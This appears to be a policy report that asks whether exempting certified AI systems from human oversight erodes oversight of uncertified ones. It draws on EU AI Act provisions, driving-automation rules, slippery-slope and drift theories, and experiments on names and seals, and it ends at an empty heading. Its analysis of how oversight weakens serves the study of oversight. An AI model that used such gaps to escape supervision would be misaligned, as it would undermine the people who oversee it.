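# Does relaxing human oversight for certified AI systems weaken oversight of uncertified ones?

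## What an oversight exemption is, and how it could spread

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives the car by itself in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. While it runs, the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. A car in the next lane may also steer, brake and keep its distance, and when nothing goes wrong the ride feels much the same. But its driver must watch the road the whole time, because no authority has approved that car to drive without supervision.

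When a regulator or developer lets one AI system run with less supervision, people might also supervise similar systems less, even though the old rule still applies to them. For example, the approval of Drive Pilot might lead drivers of other cars to look up less often. Nobody appears to have measured the whole sequence, from an exemption for one system to a change in how people supervise another, so an answer has to come from theory, experiments and related cases such as cars, medical devices and software agents.

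In this report, human oversight means a person's duty and ability to watch an AI system, check its output and step in. A certified system is one that a regulator, an independent body or its own developer has tested and approved for use with less human oversight. Who did the testing matters, because a developer has a financial stake in the result. An uncertified system is a similar system that lacks this approval and still requires full oversight. It is not necessarily worse, since its developer may never have applied for approval. An exemption is a rule that removes or loosens a requirement for some systems and keeps it for the rest. Spillover is a change in how people oversee uncertified systems, caused by an exemption for certified ones.

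### Supervision in use and review before sale

People use "exemption" for two largely unrelated things. One frees a person from supervising a system while it runs, as with the Drive Pilot driver. The other lets a manufacturer sell a product without first submitting it to a regulator for review.

A program that marks suspected fractures on X-rays could be exempted from review or from supervision. If a regulator lets the maker sell it without review, the radiologist still reads every image, and has more reason than before to read carefully. If a regulator instead approves the program to sign off normal X-rays on its own, the radiologist stops reading some of them, and the maker has probably had to produce a good deal of evidence first. Because review exemptions leave users to catch more of the errors, and supervision exemptions usually require more review, evidence that a review exemption did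 no harm is weak evidence about supervision exemptions. It still has some bearing on spillover, because users may assume that anything on sale has passed some kind of test.

### Driving levels, device clearance and permission prompts

Much of the evidence comes from three systems of rules. For cars, the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 and above, automated driving, the system drives the car under stated conditions, and nobody in the car has to watch the road while it does. A Level 3 car still needs someone ready to take over on request, while a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help. The levels describe what a system is designed to do, so a Level 2 classification doesn't mean that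 a car was tested for Level 3 and failed. Permission to sell or operate a car is separate from its level. In Europe a public authority grants approval, while in the United States manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a pre-sale review of medical devices called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The FDA can exempt whole types of device from this review, and Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, petitioned for such an exemption. Clearance determines only whether the company may sell the device; whether a doctor must check each result depends on the use the company markets it for.

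AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, often need the user's approval before they run a command or delete a file. Users can permanently approve a type of command, or switch to something like Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check replaces many of the permission prompts. The developer tests this arrangement and the user accepts it, with no regulator involved. The exemption more often covers certain actions than a whole product. One person may therefore supervise exempt and non-exempt work on the same screen within an hour, which makes agents a likely place for habits to carry over from one to the other.

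### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a detailed duty of human oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The EU duty covers "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that must pass an outside check under product law. The others are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (cited in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

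The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

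Certification does not exempt a system from Article 14. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, either an independent body or the provider, depending on the product, must carry out a conformity assessment. For AI in regulated products, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, makes the Article 14 requirements part of that assessment, so a system passes partly because people can oversee it. The "commensurate" clause does not reduce the requirements for systems that pass, although one could argue that good test results lower a system's risk and so justify lighter measures under it. The only explicit exception in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Normally two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration,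 border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, regardless of how well the system performed in tests.

Product law can also provide relief from oversight duties. The amended Act lets the Commission limit specific duties, including oversight, for AI in certain products if the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. The Act mostly does not apply to some other products, such as vehicles and aircraft, whose own laws are supposed to adopt matching requirements later. Legislators added machinery to this group in 2026. Vehicle law therefore governs the two cars in the traffic jam, and Article 14 does not directly apply to either.

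A different door out of the high-risk class is the filter in Article 6(3). By the text of the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
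- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the filter. For example, software that sorts school applications by grade level may use it, but software that ranks the applicants may not.

The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. It must document its reasoning, register the system and show the file to authorities on request, but nobody has to test the system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, providers should read the four conditions narrowly and cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a human to the process. The filter exempts a system from the oversight duty and the accompanying review before sale, but the exemption depends on how small the system's task is, not on how reliable the system is.

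None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without further certification. Among these existing systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

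Soares (2026) collected objections to this arrangement in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, while legislators were still negotiating. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might "remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if nobody substantially altered it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive for companies to rush their riskiest products to market, because those carry the most obligations.

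The delay loosens oversight duties without any certification. By 2028 an employer could be running an older hiring program with no Article 14 duty and a newer one with the full duty, only because they launched at different times. Staff might well conclude that checking is optional. That is a different lesson from "tested systems need less watching", so a study of the delay would not settle whether certifying some systems weakens oversight of others.

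### How an exemption could spread

The most direct route is user habit. Someone who spends months using a system that needs no monitoring gets out of practice at monitoring, or comes to believe that systems of this kind generally don't need it, and then starts using one that does.

Marketing can reach people who have never used a certified system. Once some products may legally run unsupervised, the makers of other products have a reason to describe theirs in the same terms. The United Kingdom has legislated on who may call a car self-driving. In the EU, under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would consider a provider's advertising and product positioning as well as its terms of service. A clause ruling out high-risk uses would not help a company whose sales material promotes them. However, this check concerns how the law classifies a product and does not directly address how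 closely customers watch it.

Institutional drift is slower. Regulators, firms or professions widen an exemption bit by bit, through new rules, generous reinterpretation or lax enforcement. The AI Act formally allows some widening. The Commission may add conditions to the Article 6(3) filter if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. It must also delete conditions when the evidence shows that protection requires it, and no change may lower the overall level of protection. Drift becomes spillover when the exemption leads an institution to relax oversight of systems that nobody has tested. If a regulator instead tests and approves ten more systems, people will watch those ten less, but this is an intended effect of the policy rather than spillover.

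Any of these routes would produce erosion, meaning weaker oversight of uncertified systems. An exemption may also have no effect, if people distinguish certified systems from uncertified ones or never paid much attention to the rules. Or it may have a contrast effect, in which people take the lack of a mark of approval as a warning and watch uncertified products more closely. These effects can occur together. Drivers might grow careless while an alarmed regulator tightens enforcement, and a study that measured only the total effect could find no change.

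### What would prove spillover

To show spillover, a researcher would have to measure how well people oversee uncertified systems before and after an exemption, and do the same in a comparison group that got no exemption. Write *A* for oversight where the exemption applies and *B* for oversight where it does not:

spillover = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

Suppose hospital staff who use an uncertified program catch 80 of every 100 errors that researchers plant in its output. A year after regulators exempt a rival program, the staff catch 70. Over the same year, the figure falls from 80 to 74 in a country with no exemption. The exemption then accounts for 4 of the 10 additional missed errors, and the other 6 would have been missed anyway. If the figure in the other country had fallen to 65 instead, the results would point to a contrast effect, because the decline would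 have been smaller with the exemption than without it.

A general decline in vigilance proves little about the effect of an exemption. Automation bias is old and well documented, including in aviation, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, and it can arise without an exemption. People relax as a system becomes familiar, as it improves, or as their workload grows. A Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road after six months might have stopped just as soon in a country where no self-driving cars are sold.

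The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed at the same pace without the exemption. It also assumes that the exemption does not reach the comparison group, but advertising and news cross borders easily, and this spillover would make a real effect look smaller. If the most careful users switch to the certified product, average oversight of the uncertified one falls even if no individual becomes less careful, so a good study would follow the same people over time. Random assignment would deal with much of this, but regulators rarely grant exemptions at random.

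Choosing what to measure is also a problem. Accident counts depend on both the quality of the machine and the attention of the person overseeing it. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways of testing oversight: checklists, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have been trained, and trials, in which researchers record whether people monitoring a system detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A checklist would almost certainly miss spillover, because the button and the training certificate remain even when people stop paying attention. Trials could catch it, but they cost far more, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Trials also have to count correct overrides separately from all overrides, because a nervous user who rejects everything will look vigilant if only the total is counted.

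## Why an exemption might spread, and why it might not

The worry that an exemption will spread is a slippery slope argument. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses the term for any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later bring about decision B, which you oppose. Here A lets certified systems run with less oversight, and B lets uncertified ones do the same. A clear line between the two helps only if other people keep to it. Volokh concedes that A would rarely lead to B if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and held simple preferences. His mechanisms depend on the ways real people differ from this. He wrote about legislatures and courts, and only suggests that the analysis may carry over to administrative decisions such as the approval of a car.

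### How the rule could loosen for everyone

Some people dislike unequal rules more than they dislike either strict or lax ones. In Volokh's example, a state can offer no school vouchers, vouchers for secular private schools only, or vouchers for all private schools. A direct move from none to all would get 50% of the vote and fail, while vouchers for secular schools would get 60% and pass. But 20% of voters, who wanted no vouchers, think excluding religious schools is worse than including them. Once the secular scheme exists, they vote to extend it, and the extension also passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the people who wanted vouchers for secular schools only end up with the result they like least.

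The makers of uncertified AI systems could complain that two programs doing the same job face different rules. Officials who want to supervise everyone might still prefer supervising nobody to a rule that favours firms rich enough to pay for testing. Courts sometimes strike down a whole rule because of an exemption. According to Volokh, an American court would probably strike down an entire ban on picketing outside homes if the legislature had exempted labour pickets.

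I don't expect the demand for equal treatment to be strong where the test is public and open to all, because passing a test is a better reason for different treatment than most laws have. I expect it to be stronger where the line looks arbitrary, as with the launch dates that will decide which hiring programs are exempt from the EU's oversight duty. Withdrawing the exemption would also restore equality, so the demand could either spread the exemption or end it.

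Laws can also change what people believe. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides assumed the phone decision was right and argued only about how far it applied to the internet. Volokh thinks it is often sensible to rely on the law in this way. Someone who knows nothing about peyote can reasonably guess from the ban that it is dangerous. He conjectures that the law sways opinion most where people have no strong views, trust the authority and see the question as one for experts. Whether a driver-assistance system needs watching is probably such a question for most drivers.

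People may also remember a broader reason than the one the authority gave. The Court's reasoning on phone numbers relied partly on callers knowing that the phone company keeps records. That argument did not fit the internet, and by 2001 it had dropped out of the debate. People could likewise forget the conditions on Drive Pilot's approval and remember only that the authorities now let cars drive themselves. Volokh adds that people may misjudge how the first step turned out. If accidents fell after an exemption because all software had improved, people might still credit the exemption, especially if the officials who had backed it also evaluated it.

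Small steps meet less resistance than large ones. Voters and journalists have limited time, so they tend to ignore minor changes or defer to the institutions that propose them, and opponents don't want to look extreme for fighting a small change. A regulator might raise the permitted speed for automated driving a little at a time, then let manufacturers vouch for minor changes to an approved model, then for larger ones. Only the last steps would count as spillover, since the earlier ones still involve testing. Each step also makes the next look more moderate. In an experiment that Volokh cites, people split evenly over whether a cheap or a mid-range camera was the better deal. When the choice included a third, expensive model, the mid-range camera beat the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

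Exemptions also create interest groups. Volokh expects a legal marijuana industry would lobby for the right to advertise. The interests are less clear with AI, because a company that has paid for certification gains if its uncertified competitors still have to tell customers to supervise their products.

### How practice could slip while the rule stays

People can stop following a rule that nobody has changed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one version of this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's boosters. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected that managers had broken the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

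Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how the danger came to look acceptable. When a flight had less damage than the one before it, or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't expect very unusual incidents to recur, and they took frequent ones as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that it was safe to fly. Schedules and budgets left no time or money for a thorough study of problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan found the same pattern in the loss of Columbia in 2003, which involved foam that broke off during launch.

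An overseer who skips a check will usually miss nothing. If a program makes one error in 500 outputs, someone who skips 50 checks has about a 90% chance of missing no errors. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, describes how skipping checks becomes routine in health care. Staff leave out a safety procedure, no patient is harmed, and the omission becomes normal practice. An exemption could start the same process if people get weeks of good results from a certified system they rightly leave unchecked, then stop checking a similar uncertified one.

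NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so Vaughan's account suggests that overseers would be more likely to get used to small, ambiguous errors than to glaring ones. But regulators might not notice this happening. NASA's senior reviewers relied on the project teams for information, its safety staff relied on the agency for funding, and its independent safety panel inspected only occasionally. A regulator that learns about oversight mainly from the reports of the companies doing it is in much the same position.

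Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied a different accident. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, attributes it partly to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, sets out his theory as a cycle:

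1. Designers write rules for the worst case.
2. Staff follow the rules and find that ordinary days rarely call for most of them.
3. Teams work out quicker methods of their own, and every day without an incident makes these more habitual.
4. An emergency makes the teams depend on each other, and each assumes that the others still follow the written procedure.

After the accident, designers tend to add more rules, which widens the gap and starts the cycle again.

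NASA's engineers examined warning signs and accepted them. Practical drift, in which people gradually stop following a rule, can happen without warning signs if the rule requires more than the daily work seems to need. A hospital might come to assume that the vendor tests every software update, while the vendor assumes that doctors check every output. Staff who see a similar program run unattended have one more reason to think the rule for their own program is excessive.

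It is unclear how common such drift is. Bisbey notes that there has been little direct empirical study of the theory and that what researchers know comes from investigations after accidents, which leave out workplaces that drifted without harm. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on risk engineering, quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks the usual result is "a drift to success", as people learn to cope with uncertainty. For example, a reviewer who is required to read every output but skips some routine ones to spend more time on difficult cases may catch more errors.

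### Trust and skill

Trust could spread much faster than habits. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes trust transfer, a theory that began in marketing and e-commerce research. In this theory, people who meet an unfamiliar product rely on the trust they already have in a brand, an institution or an older technology. More trust carries over when the tasks are similar, according to earlier research the paper cites.

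A driver who has enjoyed being driven by a certified car might pay less attention from the first day in an uncertified one that steers similarly. The driver might also trust the uncertified car because they assume that a regulator that approves some systems has vetted the rest. In both cases the driver is relying on trust in place of knowledge about the second car, so the trust should fade as they get to know it. A well-publicised crash of a certified car might similarly make drivers distrust uncertified ones.

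Sun and colleagues surveyed people in China and the United States to build a scale for measuring trust in generative AI. They did not test whether trust moves from certified systems to uncertified ones, which would need experiments with pairs of systems. Trust also differs from oversight, because people may trust a program and still check it if their job depends on doing so.

Loss of skill is a separate problem. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that overseers stay competent only through practice, and that AI takes over the work that gave them that practice. In its hypothetical example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any may lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. The article recommends that overseers regularly work without the AI system, as pilots do without the autopilot.

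The lawyer in this example loses skill even under full oversight. An exemption would also reduce practice at reviewing. That loss may be small, because a system reliable enough to be exempted makes few errors for its overseers to practise on. It would matter more if the exemption removed most of a person's reviewing work and left only an occasional uncertified case.

### Why the boundary might hold

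A contrast effect requires users to know that some systems are certified, notice that theirs is not, and treat that as a reason to check it. The second step is the most likely to fail, because the maker of an uncertified product has no reason to point out that it lacks certification. A regulator could require a visible warning, or a display that looks different when the user must stay alert.

Volokh accepts that some mechanisms make a later step (B) less likely after a first one (A). He also thinks a first exception usually leaves a rule's influence intact, because people still believe there is a rule with a rare exception. A second may do little damage if its justification is equally clear. But as exceptions accumulate, some people conclude that the exceptions have become the rule. If he is right, one well-explained exemption for tested systems is much less dangerous than a dozen exemptions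 on different grounds.

Snook's theory can also be used to argue for exemptions. If people drift from rules because they demand effort that seems pointless, removing the duty of oversight where it does the least good should make people more willing to follow it elsewhere. In a footnote to the full article, Volokh makes a related point about politics, that refusing A can itself lead to B, for instance if voters turn against A's opponents for seeming obstinate. A regulator that insists on constant supervision of systems that plainly work might lose support for supervising any AI system.

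An exemption for certified programs can also give reviewers more time to check uncertified ones. Similarly, Charles Lave argued in Access Magazine that higher speed limits on safe American highways let police patrol other roads. How much this helps depends on the setting. Someone who supervises several AI agents can spend the time saved on one checking another. But a driver whose car no longer needs watching cannot supervise other cars, and a hospital may use the saved hours to employ fewer reviewers.

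Finally, an exemption that developers must earn gives them a reason to improve their systems. Customers will pay more for a system they don't have to supervise, so a developer may fix faults and submit to testing to get approval. Even a developer whose system fails the test may end up with a better product. The EU's Article 6(3) filter gives no such incentive, since it does not depend on reliability. The incentive depends on enforcing oversight of uncertified systems. If customers already leave those systems unsupervised, they gain little by paying for a certified one, so spillover would weaken the incentive to certify.

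### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could produce the same fall in attention. They differ in who changes, when, and what would reverse the change.

| Mechanism | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Demand for equal treatment | Makers and users of uncertified systems press for change, and withdrawing the exemption would also satisfy some of them |
| Attitudes changed by law | People who have never used a certified system relax after hearing of the approval, especially if they trust the authority |
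| Tolerance of small steps | A series of small extensions passes where one large extension would fail |
| Normalisation of deviance | Overseers see warning signs, record them and come to accept them |
| Practical drift | Practice departs furthest from the written rule where the rule asks for more than daily work seems to need, even without warning signs |
| Trust transfer | People relax from their first use of an uncertified system, and more so if it resembles the certified one |
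| Loss of practice | Former users of certified systems miss more errors even when they try hard, and training restores their performance |
| Contrast effect | People check uncertified systems more closely when the missing approval is visible, and stop doing so when it is hidden |
| Freed attention | Oversight improves only where the same people or budget cover both kinds of system |
| Incentive to certify | Developers improve and submit more systems, whether or not users change their behaviour |

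An experiment lasting an afternoon could detect trust transfer or a contrast effect, but it would miss a loss of skill that takes months or a change in the law that takes years. The remedies also differ, since a clearer label might correct misplaced trust but would not help a reviewer who has forgotten how to find errors.

### How much spread would cancel the gain

An exemption can cause some spillover and still leave people safer, if overseers use the freed attention well. An invented example shows where the balance lies. Suppose uncertified systems produce 1,000 failures a year and overseers catch 40% of them, or 400. After an exemption for certified systems, overseers have more time and catch 50% of the failures in the uncertified systems they still watch. But people stop overseeing a share *s* of uncertified use, and catch nothing there. The number of failures caught is then

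500 × (1 − *s*)

Overseers catch 450 failures if *s* is 10%, which is more than before, and 350 if *s* is 30%, which is fewer. The two effects cancel at 20%, so oversight of uncertified systems gets worse only if *s* is above 20%.

Suppose the certified systems also produce 20 failures a year, of which overseers caught 8 before the exemption and catch none after it. Overseers then caught 408 failures in total before the exemption. To match that total, 500 × (1 − *s*) must be at least 408, which lowers the break-even share to 18.4%. Exempting the certified systems directly adds few missed failures here because those systems rarely fail. Most of the risk comes from the exemption's effect on oversight of the uncertified systems.

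For uncertified systems alone, the general condition is

*s* ≤ 1 − *c*/*c*′

where *c* is the share of failures that overseers caught before the exemption, *c*′ is the share they catch afterwards in the use they still oversee, and *s* is the share of use that they stop overseeing because of the exemption. If nobody moves the freed attention, *c*′ equals *c*, and any spread at all is a loss. If *c*′ rises only from 40% to 44%, the break-even share falls to about 9%.

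The starting point matters too. A rise from 80% to 90% is also a gain of ten points, but it offsets a spread of only 11%. Since *c*′ cannot exceed 100%, overseers who already catch 90% of failures can offset a spread of at most 10%. The risk of a net loss from exemptions is therefore higher where people supervise well than where they supervise poorly.

The formula assumes that failures are spread evenly across all use and do equal harm. If people stop watching 15% of use, and that part produces 30% of the failures, the correct value of *s* is 30%. The formula also leaves out any improvement in the systems. If developers hoping to qualify for the exemption fixed the faults behind 100 of the 1,000 failures, the break-even share, measured by uncaught failures in uncertified systems, would rise from 20% to about 33%.

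Researchers studying spillover therefore need to estimate *s* and check whether overseers shift their freed attention to uncertified systems. They could check the latter by measuring how long overseers spend on each uncertified output and whether extra time raises the share of failures they catch.

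## Experiments on names and labels

An exemption can spread through marketing only if a maker's choice of words changes how people treat its product. Researchers tested this on driver assistance systems, mainly between 2017 and 2020. More recent experiments, up to 2026, deal with seals and warning labels on AI.

### What drivers read into a name

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Teoh (2020) reports the results in *What's in a name?*. Interviewers asked each driver about two names, picked at random from five used for Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about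 automated systems* (2019), the drivers heard only the names, without car brands or descriptions. They then said whether they thought various activities would be safe while the system was running.

Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48% of drivers asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist. With Autopilot, 34% thought it safe to talk on a mobile phone, 16% to send a text and 6% to take a nap, against 3% for a nap with the other systems. Every behaviour on the list was thought safe by more drivers with Autopilot than with any other system, and responses to the other four names differed less from each other.

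About 800 drivers answered for each name, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The answers also had little to do with how the systems worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it uses a camera to check where they are looking, but far more people thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

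In a statement to Digital Trends, Tesla said the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" (*Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*). It added that owners get clear instructions before they use Autopilot and while it is running.

Random assignment answers a different objection, that the people asked about Autopilot might have been more reckless or less well informed than the rest. Since each name went to a similar mix of drivers, the gap must come from the name and whatever people had already heard about it. Autopilot was in the news a good deal by 2018, so some of the 15 points may reflect Tesla's reputation more than the word. The survey also doesn't show whether Tesla's instructions correct the impression once somebody owns the car. IIHS later surveyed owners as well, and regulators have since ruled on Tesla's names. But people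 who don't own the car matter too, because some of them will buy, rent or borrow one and will start with the impression the name gives them.

Modest names can also mislead. In an online survey by MIT's AgeLab, described in *What's in a Name* (Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, 2017), people expected less automation from driver assistance systems with "Cruise" in the name. "Assist" confused them, because they could not tell whether the system was assisting the driver or the driver was assisting the system. In another online survey, *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is), with separate ratings for steering, speed and monitoring the road. Drivers understood several of the terms differently from their technical definitions. Replacing "auto" with "assist"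 in a system's name would not necessarily give drivers a correct idea of their job.

### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an experiment that put 90 drivers from the Washington, DC area on a real motorway. None of them had used a Level 2 system. Unlike a telephone survey, the experiment could show what people do in a car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motoring clubs, paid for the study.

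All the participants drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the logos covered. Half had learned about a system called "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half had learned about "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Within each half, some people read a booklet, some watched a video and some sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on the road. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with his hands behind his head, and the video's narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

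The drivers filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles with a researcher in the passenger seat, and filled in another.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

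Before the drive, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said they had to pay attention to the road at all times. But in all eight dangerous situations on the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive drivers were more confident than the others that the car would avoid a crash by itself. They were also more confident in 7 of 18 ordinary driving situations, where chance alone would produce about one such difference, and they were more willing to eat or talk on the phone at the wheel. If an exemption affected people in this way, a survey that asked only whether they knew the oversight rule would not detect the effect.

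The drive did not correct these beliefs. Many drivers became more confident, including about things the system could not do. The share of DriveAssist drivers who expected the car to slow down by itself for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%, although it would not have done so. After the drive, the two halves differed on only three of the eight dangerous situations, largely because the DriveAssist drivers had caught up. Drivers seem to have concluded from half an hour without problems that the car had abilities it had never needed to use.

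An earlier experiment, which Singer and Jenness describe, had the opposite result. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and had them drive a simulator three times. The people whose description left out the system's problems began with high trust and finished with the lowest trust of any group. Singer and Jenness think their own drivers rarely met a situation that could have shown them they were wrong. If so, a name that overstates what a system can do is most harmful when the system seldom fails, which is also when overseeing it is most boring.

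It is less clear whether the name made anyone a worse overseer. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the extra time with hands off the wheel is a sign of confidence rather than neglect. The best test of attention came near the end of the mapped road, when the system gave back control without notice. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) reported in its summary that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. In the raw figures, 23% of them took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of drivers given the other name. But Singer and Jenness had chosen four seconds as their cutoff, and at that cutoff the difference was not statistically significant. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some drivers may have been waiting for that instruction.

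A 2018 German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, which Singer and Jenness also cite, provides better evidence on attention. People who had read material encouraging trust in an automated car looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash than people who had read material discouraging it. However, the car had a Level 3 system, which allows drivers to look away, and the experiment varied the system's description, not its name.

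The AAA experiment changed the name together with the photographs, the tone of voice and the enthusiasm of the demonstrator, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. This hardly matters for the marketing route, because real advertising changes all of these at once. It matters more to a regulator that wants to ban a word, because a new name would change little if the photographs and the sales talk caused most of the effect.

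Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three situations involving AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to those judgements, but "trustworthy" led people to expect the technology to be easier to use and made them more inclined to see it as well-meaning.

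### Seals on AI products

Unlike a name, a seal usually means that someone other than the maker has checked the product. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland about AI for tasks such as route planning, hiring and medical diagnosis. A certification label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, and more so when the stakes were high. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Christina Pfeuffer put traffic-light ratings of trustworthiness on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. People trusted the products with better ratings more and thought they were worth more money. Labels for data security and privacy also raised trust.

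A larger experiment found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people, recruited in Germany, to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to hand any part of it to an investment adviser. One group was told only that the adviser was an AI program. A second was told that the program had a certificate from TÜV, the organisation that inspects German cars, and a third that it had been mathematically proven to work correctly. The fourth group had a human adviser.

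| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| No information about testing | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The investment's reported return mattered more. People who read afterwards that it had gained 10% a year trusted the adviser much more than those who read that it had lost 3% a year.

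The money was imaginary, and the description of the certificate included a warning that it did not guarantee the program worked correctly. Few real seals come with such a warning, so the experiment may understate the effect of a seal. Tausch and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that a label may help a product people distrust but add nothing to one they already trust enough. One of them had used the same explanation for an earlier null result in 2024.

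People did think they understood the program better when they read that it had passed a check. The difference was statistically significant and was clearest for the mathematical proof. This could weaken oversight even if trust stays the same, because people who feel sure of how a program works have less reason to look for unexpected behavior.

People also assume that a seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that certified the business practices and security of online shops. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, even though nobody had checked product quality. Similarly, a certificate for one function of an AI system might make users less careful with functions it does not cover. For example, people whose car is approved to drive itself in slow motorway traffic might be less attentive on a country road, where the car still needs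 a driver.

All of these experiments measured what people think of the product that carries the seal. The people who saw an AI adviser without a certificate did not learn that other advisers had one, so their responses can't show spillover, which is the effect on unmarked products when people know that marked ones exist. The best-known experiments on spillover used news headlines.

### What people infer when a mark is missing

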